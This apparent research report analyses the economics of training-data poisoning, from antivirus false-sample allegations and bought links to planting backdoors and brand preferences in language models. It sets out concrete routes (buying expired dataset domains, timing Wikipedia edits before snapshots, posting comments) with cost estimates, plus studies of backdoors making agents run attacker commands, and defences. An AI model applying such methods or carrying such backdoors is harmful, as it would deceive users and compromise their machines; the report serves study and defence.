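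Two weeks after the first story, Reuters published e-mails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows* reports that in one of them, from July 2009, he accused AVG of poaching his staff and wrote of wanting "to smack them with their falses". According to another, a similar trick had helped the company in China in 2002 and 2003. An unnamed Chinese expert told Reuters that the trick had worked and customers had switched to Kaspersky. The company responded that the e-mails might not be genuine. Even if they are, they do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG.

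AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples about four times a year until early 2013, which roughly fits the years the former employees gave. But Microsoft was still receiving junk files that October, so more than one attacker may have been involved. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Boris Sharov, who ran the Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he wasn't sure Kaspersky would have attacked rivals deliberately, and questioned the timing of the accusation.

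Kaspersky Lab and Dr.Web do admit to experiments. Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal in 2010 (Reuters says ten), labelled them malicious, and told the press afterwards. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. Sharov said Dr.Web had sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory, openly describing them as clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and half of all the products did a week later.

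The experiments show that a false label could spread through the industry in days. The two companies that ran them were angry about copying, and their motive was close to that of artists who use Nightshade, which harms copiers only if they copy. The secret campaign that the former employees described would have gone much further, by damaging working programs on the computers of customers who had copied nothing.

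### Fake reviews, recommendations and bought links

An online shop can rank products by average star rating without a trained model, and a fake five-star review raises that average. The financial motive is easy to document. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller of weight-loss pills on Amazon who had paid a website for favourable reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, the seller had told the website's operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell.

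Recommendation systems do learn from the public. They find products that the same people buy, view or rate highly, and recommend one to people who have shown interest in the other. In 2002 Amazon's page for a devotional book by the American television preacher Pat Robertson began to recommend a sex manual. Amazon found that hundreds of customers had visited both pages, evidently as a joke and not for money.

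A seller could do the same thing for profit, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a seller has succeeded, because shops do not publish how they use each rating. A seller who buys reviews to raise a star average may also unintentionally skew the shop's recommendation model, if the shop trains it on the same reviews.

Search engines faced a similar problem with links. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link from one website to another as a vote and gave more weight to votes from sites that had many themselves. Website owners soon began to buy links. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of paid links, many on unrelated sites, had helped put the department store J.C. Penney at the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" over the Christmas season. Google demoted the store, which fell dozens of places within days. J.C. Penney denied knowing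 about the links and dismissed its search consultants.

One way to distinguish poisoning from gaming a formula is to ask whether the planted data changes how the system judges things the attacker never touched. A paid link mostly raises the page it points to, and a fake review changes one product's average rating. But the word-stuffed messages sent to SpamBayes changed how it classified mail from unrelated senders, and the doctored files sent to Microsoft changed how its system classified genuine printer software. Microsoft's system generated signatures and may not have trained a statistical model in the modern sense, but the attack on it counts as poisoning by this test.

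| System | What outsiders could feed it | Did planted data change its judgement of other things? | Evidence of a money motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal spam filters | Mail that people marked as spam | Yes, in researchers' tests | Only the researchers' reasoning |
| Gmail's filter | Users' "not spam" reports | That was the aim, but the result is unknown | Strong, since the attackers were professional spammers |
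| Antivirus software | Samples that companies shared | Yes, for hundreds of thousands of Microsoft customers | Alleged against Kaspersky, which denies it |
| Recommendation systems | Ratings, purchases and page views | Yes, in the 2002 prank | Strong for buying reviews, weak for misleading the model |
| Search rankings | Links between websites | Mostly no | Strong |

Once a search engine demotes sites that buy links, someone can buy links for a rival to get it demoted. Bursztein reproduced a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and warned operators not to assume that the owner of a page with hundreds of fake "likes" had paid for them. Sabotage doesn't always have a financial motive. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app stores' rankings.

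### Quick results and a short route to money

In nearly all these systems, an attacker could soon find out whether a trick had worked. Graham-Cumming's earlier experiments show how much this feedback mattered. When he added random words to spam without feedback, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then used a hidden image to track which messages arrived and found a set of words that beat the filter, though only after sending 10,000 messages to one user. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack. Bursztein likewise advised operators to give attackers as little information as possible, and to delay it.

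The systems also took in new data often, so attackers didn't have to wait long for a return. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its spam filter about once a week, and Microsoft's antivirus system produced its false alarms a day after the doctored files arrived. But operators could undo the damage quickly, as Microsoft did within eight hours, so an attacker who wanted a lasting effect had to keep paying for new attempts. Both Gmail's spammers and whoever was sending bad samples to AVG came back several times.

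These attackers could profit directly, without a cashier like those in the 2006 chat channels. A spammer who got past Gmail's filter already had something to advertise, and a shop that rose in the search results made more sales.

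## What does it cost to poison a large AI model?

A spammer who flooded Gmail with false "not spam" reports could soon see whether more spam was arriving. Someone who poisons a chatbot's pre-training data may wait months for the next model, and post-training may then remove the effect. The attacker also has to get past the crawlers and filters that decide which text a developer keeps. A rough formula for the cost is

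cost = (n ÷ p) × c

where *n* is the number of planted items that must reach the final training data, *p* is the inclusion probability and *c* is the price of planting one item. If an attack needs 250 items and one in a thousand gets through, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Researchers have mostly measured *n* and *p* in separate experiments. Both depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and where the attacker plants the material.

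### Buying expired web addresses

The makers of large picture datasets rarely distribute the pictures, because of copyright and the cost of storage. They publish a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of these websites had since closed. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and then decide what later downloaders receive.

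The team estimated this cost for ten datasets. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have paid for domains holding at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million captioned pictures. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures, or nearly 700 for each dollar. Anyone who then downloads the pictures afresh without checking them will almost certainly get the attacker's versions, because the addresses are already on the list. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures.

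The team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset to find out whether people still used the lists. They recorded each request and replied with an error message instead of a picture. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious buyer could have altered.

Researchers tested whether a small number of poisoned pictures could affect a model by swapping pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image-recognition model on it. Each attack used 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make the model misjudge one particular image. Attacks meant to attach a wrong label, such as "apple", succeeded for six of ten images. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded for nine of another ten. Buying the domains needed for each set of ten would have cost less than $1,000 in total. The results cover only one image model, and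 the method only works on datasets that people distribute as lists of web addresses.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month in English, instead of letting crawlers copy its live site. Many training datasets include these snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that articles were copied in such a regular order that they could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. In 18 months of editing records, about a third of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot.

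The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected account blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Smaller editions may be more exposed. Of the 35 other languages they analysed, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the median was 8.2%.

The value of these edits depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would have poisoned about 0.27% of that data. In Dolma 3, the newer open dataset, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues, so the same edits would reach about 0.004% of them. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of data and the second a share of documents, but the attacker's share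 has clearly fallen a long way. Whether that makes the attack harder depends on whether a model responds to the share of poison in its data or to the amount.

### Which planted behaviours survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo-style models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean data. They tested four planted behaviours separately.

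| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models did |
| Obeying dangerous requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
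| Preferring one product, or a false fact, in comparisons | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

When the gibberish test was repeated with less and less poison, the behaviour still clearly survived at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), but not at a tenth of that rate.

The failure to make models obey dangerous requests is only partly reassuring. The models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and the team suspected they were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. All the models had trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full dataset.

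### Why 250 documents were enough for a backdoor

An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data becomes more expensive as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning requires a fixed share. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each dataset. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including three runs of each combination and extra runs that varied the amount of clean text.

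The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but the team saw no success with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with an attack that needs to poison 0.1% of the training data. Nobody has tested the last row, which uses 10 trillion tokens, the minimum Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5's training text.

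| Training data | 250 documents as a share | Documents of the same length needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | About 6 million |

If the number of poisoned documents needed stays at 250, collecting more text doesn't make the attack more expensive. It may make it cheaper, since drawing on more websites gives the attacker more places to plant documents. Souly and colleagues pointed out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data. The kind of behaviour being planted probably matters too. A trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so the extra clean text contains little that would contradict the poisoned documents.

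Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they post-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000.

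These backdoors were all narrow, with a fixed phrase triggering one simple change in behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, called them "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the models on clean text. Poisoning a finished chatbot may therefore take more than the 250 documents that put a simple backdoor into a model.

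### Behaviours that take more poison

A more damaging backdoor has needed far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. All the post-training was clean and included practice on real command-line tasks.

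At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived and was more effective in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text that could appear in a user's own request, the planted command appeared at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Clean models never produced the command. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

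The team also tried the rare trigger with only 2,500 documents, a poison rate of 0.0005%. The command then appeared for 1.4% of requests. This was a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command slightly less often, for 0.8% of requests, so these results are too noisy to establish the minimum amount of poison needed. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and the effect here was faint.

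The result also depended on how the researchers wrote the poison. With a different style of document at the same poison rate, the largest model's figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. An outsider can't be sure which wording will work without training models to test it, which adds a fixed cost to the formula above. Even Graf and colleagues' largest test model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four servers full of specialised chips.

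Someone who simply wants to make a model worse has to plant a share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models on clean and poisoned text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. Since ε is a share, doing the same damage to a model that trains on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much poison, if *C* and *a* stay the same.

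The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks when the poison is diluted. In a simplified mathematical model, Halder and colleagues showed that *a* depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case covered by their formulas, *a* is 2/3 if the data grow only as fast as the model, and 3/2 if the data far outnumber the parameters. Diluting the poison tenfold would leave about a fifth of the damage in the first situation and about a thirtieth in the second.

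Planting false facts also seems to require a lot of poisoned text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training pre-trained models on text containing false claims. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the new text was poisoned, and 27% to 33% of the time when half was. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is surprising if repetition in clean text protects a fact. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) confirms that false documents, here collected from Facebook, can affect any answer on their topic without a trigger.

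### How much of a brand preference survives

The studies disagree about brand preferences, the behaviour with the most obvious commercial use. Zhang and colleagues found that they survived post-training. By contrast, post-training removed most of the effect from Graf and colleagues' largest model at all three poison rates they tried. The table gives the increase over a clean model in how often the poisoned model favoured the chosen company, averaged over three pairs of rivals such as Citroën and Renault:

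| Poison rate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

After post-training, planting a hundred times as much poison had almost no extra effect. The remaining 2 to 3 points may be chance, because clean models of different sizes scored from 51.3% to 56.5% on the same test. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its tilt, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Labels that made the exchanges look like chat transcripts also made them easier to filter out, but when the team removed the labels, the largest model kept no tilt.

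The two teams used different post-training data, which could explain the disagreement, and neither team tested a model of commercial size.

### Commenting on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues estimate that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, after allowing for pages without comments, failed text extraction and filtering. Their introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. The difference matters little in practice, since an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at 0.13% and 170,000 at 0.15% to get 250 documents into the data.

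About 5.5% of captured comments pass all three stages of filtering. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality-scoring program passed 47.1% of what remained. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so the filters seem to respond mainly to the page around the comment. The team also had an AI model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed. Survival did not improve significantly, so an attacker can't easily raise the inclusion probability by writing better comments.

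The estimate counts every page with comments, 3.4% of the total, which probably overstates how many a stranger could use. A larger count found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages cuts the inclusion probability to about 0.03%, and some of them will have spam protection that the researchers could not see. But an attacker can skip pages without a comment box at no cost. A comment that does appear on a page has about a 4% chance of inclusion, so some 6,300 of them would put 250 into the data.

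Neither 6,300 nor 190,000 measures what a working backdoor requires, because no experiment has carried one all the way from a comment box to a finished chatbot. The experiments also used different kinds of text. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, whereas the comments in the filter test were fluent and averaged 37.5 words.

Comments are better suited to planting brand preferences, because the poison consists of ordinary sentences, but the attack takes more comments. The lowest poison rate in the table above, 0.001%, left a tilt of 2.3 points after post-training. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens of training data would have to include about 2 million poisoned comments of about 50 tokens each. If 4% of posted comments end up in the final data, an attacker would have to post about 50 million.

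Advertising networks sell space on other people's websites to anyone, but text placed this way has an inclusion probability close to zero. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. The team then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, which does load them. Most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that text extraction can't read, and the little readable text came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code. The test left out sponsored articles, which a website publishes as part of its own pages.

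### No test on a frontier model

No public experiment has poisoned the pre-training of any of today's most capable commercial models. The largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the minimum Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. In the closest test on a commercial model, Souly and colleagues post-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, through OpenAI's paid service. They supplied all the training examples themselves, which an outsider poisoning a developer's own training could not do.

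Extrapolating from small models gives conflicting answers about how vulnerable large ones are. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because their backdoor grew stronger with model size, but the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. Developers also increasingly add a stage between pre-training and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how this stage affects poison.

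Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure how much poisoned data a backdoor requires by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones survive.

### Defences and who has adopted them

The simplest defence against the expired-domain attack is for the dataset's maker to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file. The downloader then discards any file whose code doesn't match. A buyer of an expired domain can't produce a different picture with the same code. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maker of every dataset they had studied and recorded what happened.

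| Datasets | File checks |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M, three larger LAION lists, CC3M and Conceptual 12M | Makers added hashes after the warning |
| COYO-700M | Came with a looser code that tolerates small changes, which an attacker can fool |
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Had hashes, but most download programs ignored them |
| Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC and MMC4-FF | Makers released these after the paper appeared, without hashes |

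The team also added an optional check to the download program responsible for about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

Users lose data when they check files against the originals. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million, mostly for innocent reasons, and a strict check would discard them all. The makers of LAION-400M therefore left the check optional, since many users care more about accuracy than security. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it.

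"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposed two defenses for Wikipedia. The first was to copy articles into each snapshot in random order over a full day. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would remove most of the vandalism that now ends up in snapshots. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not record any change to the snapshots.

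Neither defence works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to review its pages, so developers have to rely on filtering. Zhang and colleagues expected filters to catch some gibberish but miss fluent claims about products. Graf and colleagues tested a stronger method, in which an AI model rewrites each web page in cleaner prose before training. It removed the gibberish from about 99% of poisoned documents and the trigger phrase from 93% of those meant to make a model obey dangerous requests, but 65% of the brand claims survived. Rewriting web text would thus remove much of the poison that works in small amounts but let through most of the poison that needs millions of comments.

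Graf and colleagues also suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Commercial developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell whether they already do either. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings would reach most of them.

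Agents can be checked at a later stage, because a planted command has to run before it does harm. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, but they would not help with a chatbot that recommends the wrong car.

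## When does poisoning pay, and how does that change as models gain value?

An attacker who wants money needs more than a cheap way to change a model. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because the average gain, counting the failures, has to exceed every cost. Those costs include finding people worth attacking and turning access into money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, wrote much the same idea as a formula for attacks on software:

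value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of the attack

Ransomware scores well on every term of the formula. Victims pay a lot, almost any computer that stores files is a suitable target, and criminals can get ready-made tools for collecting the ransom. The formula also explains why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

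### Adding chance, delay and penalties

Poisoning is slower and less certain than breaking into a computer. To account for this, this report extends Carlini and colleagues' formula as follows.

value = *s* × *d* × (*g* × *N*) − *C* − *F*

- *s* is the chance that the planted text still affects the finished model.
- *d* is a discount for the delay. An attacker who could double the same money in a year by other means should count a dollar that arrives in a year as 50 cents, so *d* is 0.5.
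- *g* is the profit from each affected answer, after the costs of cash-out.
- *N* is the number of affected answers.
- *C* is the cost of writing, testing and planting the material.
- *F* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost.

The attacker pays *C* and risks *F* even if the attack fails, so neither is multiplied by *s*. A larger *N* helps the attacker, because once a behaviour is in a model, reaching each additional user costs nothing.

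Both examples below assume that posting a comment costs one cent, skipping a page without a comment box costs nothing, and labour, software and test models cost $10,000. These prices are guesses. Both examples use Graf and colleagues' estimate of the inclusion probability, which is 0.13% for each page tried or about 4% for each comment posted. Zhang and colleagues found one nonsense page in FineWeb, out of the 36 that the crawls had captured. That is 2.8%, which roughly agrees with the second figure, though a single page can't establish a rate.

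### Who would pay for a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. To do the same with comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages and post about 6,300 comments. Posting would cost $63, and the whole attack just over $10,000. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the planted documents were far longer than a normal comment.

Even at this price, the backdoor is hard to sell. It makes a chatbot useless to whoever types a certain phrase, and few people would pay for that. It is also hard to prove that the backdoor works without revealing the trigger. The card thieves of 2006 proved they were honest by giving away a few working numbers and selling the rest, but a backdoor has only one trigger, and a buyer who has seen it work no longer needs the seller. Extortion has a similar problem, because a developer who has seen the trigger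 can block that phrase the same day, whereas a ransomware victim can't read the files without the key.

A backdoor that makes an agent run the attacker's command is more clearly useful because it gives the attacker some control over the user's computer. Herley cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked machines in rich countries. At that price, an attacker would need 56,000 to 100,000 machines to recover $10,000. In the experiment on agents, 2,500 documents with a rare trigger made the largest model produce the planted command for 1.4% of requests, even when it had 32 tries at each. At that rate, reaching 56,000 machines would take about 4 million requests containing the trigger, each from a different machine.

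A computer inside a bank is worth far more than 18 cents, so an attacker who targets a particular victim could earn more. But the victim must use the poisoned model, and the attacker must get the trigger into the input of the victim's agent. Someone with that much access to a bank probably has quicker ways to attack it.

### What a brand preference would cost and earn

An attack that makes a chatbot favour a brand needs no trigger and has an obvious buyer, the company that owns the brand. If the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and the attack needs a poison rate of 0.001%, the attacker has to post about 50 million comments of about 50 tokens each. To find that many comment boxes, the attacker has to try about 1.5 billion pages.

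Posting 50 million comments at a cent each costs $500,000, or $510,000 with the fixed costs. If the attacker instead paid a cent for every page tried, the total would exceed $15 million. The spam campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured sent about 350 million messages in under a month, so a large botnet could handle the volume.

The gain is harder to estimate. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports a forecast by New Street Research of 45.9 billion commercial chats on ChatGPT in 2026. If the poisoned model handles that many in a year and one in 10,000 is about the attacker's kind of product, that gives about 4.6 million chats. Graf and colleagues' largest model kept a tilt of 2.3 points after post-training at this poison rate. If 2.3% of the answers change as a result, the attack alters about 106,000 answers.

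For the value of a changed answer, the price of an advertisement is a starting point. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that one known advertiser paid $1.72 for each click in ChatGPT. At that value, the 106,000 answers are worth about $182,000. Suppose also that the attack has a one in four chance of working, that the money arrives a year later (*d* = 0.5), and that the company has a 5% chance of losing $2 million in fines, legal fees and lost sales if someone finds out. Then

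value = 0.25 × 0.5 × $182,000 − $510,000 − $100,000 ≈ −$587,000.

Several of these assumptions favour the attacker. The 2.3-point difference may be due to chance, because clean models varied by more than that. A person who clicks on an advertisement has shown more interest than one who reads a brand's name. Rijo also calculates that a ChatGPT click would be worth only about 26 cents if advertisers expected the same return they get from Google.

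To break even, the company would need to earn about $46 from each changed answer. A shoe seller won't earn that much. A carmaker that makes $1,000 on each car would break even if one reader in 22 bought a car because of the answer, but that rate seems very high for a single mention.

### Does being mentioned more often help?

The one in four chance of success may also be too high. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then asked them to recommend one and say which they would pick. In 26 categories, the brand they picked most often was not the one they named most often. The models usually named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks, named Chrome but picked Firefox, and named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines.

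The number of mentions on the web does not explain the recommendations, because the market leaders would then have won. Parikh traced the difference through three openly documented models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The shift came mainly in preference training, a part of post-training in which the model learns which of two answers is better. This stage raised the share for the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 points. Yet its training examples hardly mention brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one of the models, the better answer named the favoured brand three times.

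Parikh suspects that the taste for certain brands comes from the AI models that judge which answers are better. In the one case where GPT-4o was the only judge, preference training moved the picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends. A company that had spent $500,000 on comments could lose its advantage during preference training for reasons neither it nor the developer could foresee.

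But pre-training still matters in Parikh's results. One model that had only been pre-trained completed the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", the completion was Chrome in 10. Web text evidently links some brands with advice and others with fame. Planted comments that read like advice, as Graf and colleagues' did, might therefore have more effect than their number suggests, though nobody has tested whether they can change a real recommendation.

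### Does the cost grow with the training data?

The $500,000 estimate for posting is based on the assumption that planting a brand preference requires poisoning a fixed share of the training data. Simple backdoors instead require a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. If the same is true of brand preferences, posting would cost almost nothing.

Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the amount of poisoned text from the poison rate. The table pairs smaller and larger models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text, at poison rates that differ by a factor of ten. The last two columns show how much more often the poisoned model preferred the chosen company than a clean model did.

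| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | About 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | About 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | About 600,000 | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | About 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | About 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
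| 709 million | 0.01% | About 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the training data does. At the same poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 709-million-parameter model tilted almost twice as far as the 65-million-parameter one. The two tilted about equally when trained on similar amounts of poison. The middle pair fits this pattern less well. After post-training, the pattern no longer holds because the larger models keep much less of what they learned.

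If the 520,000 poisoned tokens that affected the largest model were enough for any model, an attacker would need about 10,400 comments in the final data. Getting them there would mean trying 8 million pages and posting 260,000 comments. Posting would cost $2,600 and the whole attack $12,600. With the other assumptions unchanged, the attack's value would rise from −$587,000 to −$90,000. An attacker who did not fear a penalty would net about $10,000.

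This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since 10 trillion tokens is about 190 times as much text as the largest model was trained on. Studies of planted facts also give mixed support. *Misinformation Without Triggers* tested small models whose training data included 100 to 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. At half a billion parameters, the average preference score for the false answer rose from 0.17 to 0.61, while models trained on true statements instead stayed below 0.1. But in a related test, with 999 false statements spread across all the targets, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters never produced a planted capital in answer to 55 prompts. Poisoning may therefore shift a model's probabilities without changing the answers customers see.

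*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a different limit. An 8-billion-parameter model received further training on documents asserting 40 false facts. With one document per fact, it treated the facts as true 8% of the time. This rose to 28% with 100 documents per fact but only 32% with 500, so most of the gain came from the first 100. The model had already finished pre-training, and the false documents did not have to compete with trillions of tokens of other text.

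In *Layer of Truth*, models tended to keep the correct answer through long stretches of poisoned training and then switch abruptly. If commercial models behave this way, an attacker can't tell beforehand how much poisoned data is enough, and buying slightly too little gets them almost nothing for the money.

### Cheaper ways to the same money

A profitable attack can still never happen because the attacker could earn more by doing something else. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most of the two billion people then online escaped harm, although most of them ignored security advice. Many people used a pet's name as a password, for example, which seems easy to exploit. They suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name for online banking, that software can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%.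 A thief would then get into one account for every million people tried, and 100 thieves with the same idea would have to share that account.

Their other example is an attack on European bank cards that let a thief pay without knowing the PIN. The attack worked, but European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN at the time, so a thief had little reason to use it.

Poisoners have the same problems. If Citroën's admirers and Renault's admirers both plant comments, both sides pay and the effects may cancel out. A company that wants to appear in more chatbot conversations also has easier ways to do it.

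The price of showing an ad a thousand times in ChatGPT fell from about $60 at launch to nearly $25 in some cases within weeks, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI introduces cost-per-click ads in ChatGPT amid declining CPM rates* (2026). At $25, a company could put its name in 106,000 conversations for $2,650. The brand attack costs about 190 times as much if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, and nearly five times as much even if a fixed amount is enough. The ad also appears immediately, and the company can stop it.

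A recommendation in the chatbot's own words probably persuades more people than an advertisement beside it, but nobody knows how many more. The advertisements have sold little so far. Digiday cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that found 0.37% of paid visits from ChatGPT to American shops led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% of paid visits from Google. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies were complaining about the results in August.

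Some sellers, such as counterfeiters and unlicensed pharmacies, can't advertise because platforms would turn them away. Such sellers paid for spam in 2008, and they have more reason than Citroën to pay for poisoned data.

In retrieval manipulation, a seller plants a page for chatbots to look up. The seller can check the result by asking a question, then rewrite the page and try again. In the formula, *s* goes up with each attempt, *d* is close to 1 and *C* is the price of a few web pages. Retrieval manipulation is better for the seller than poisoning on every term except duration and reach.

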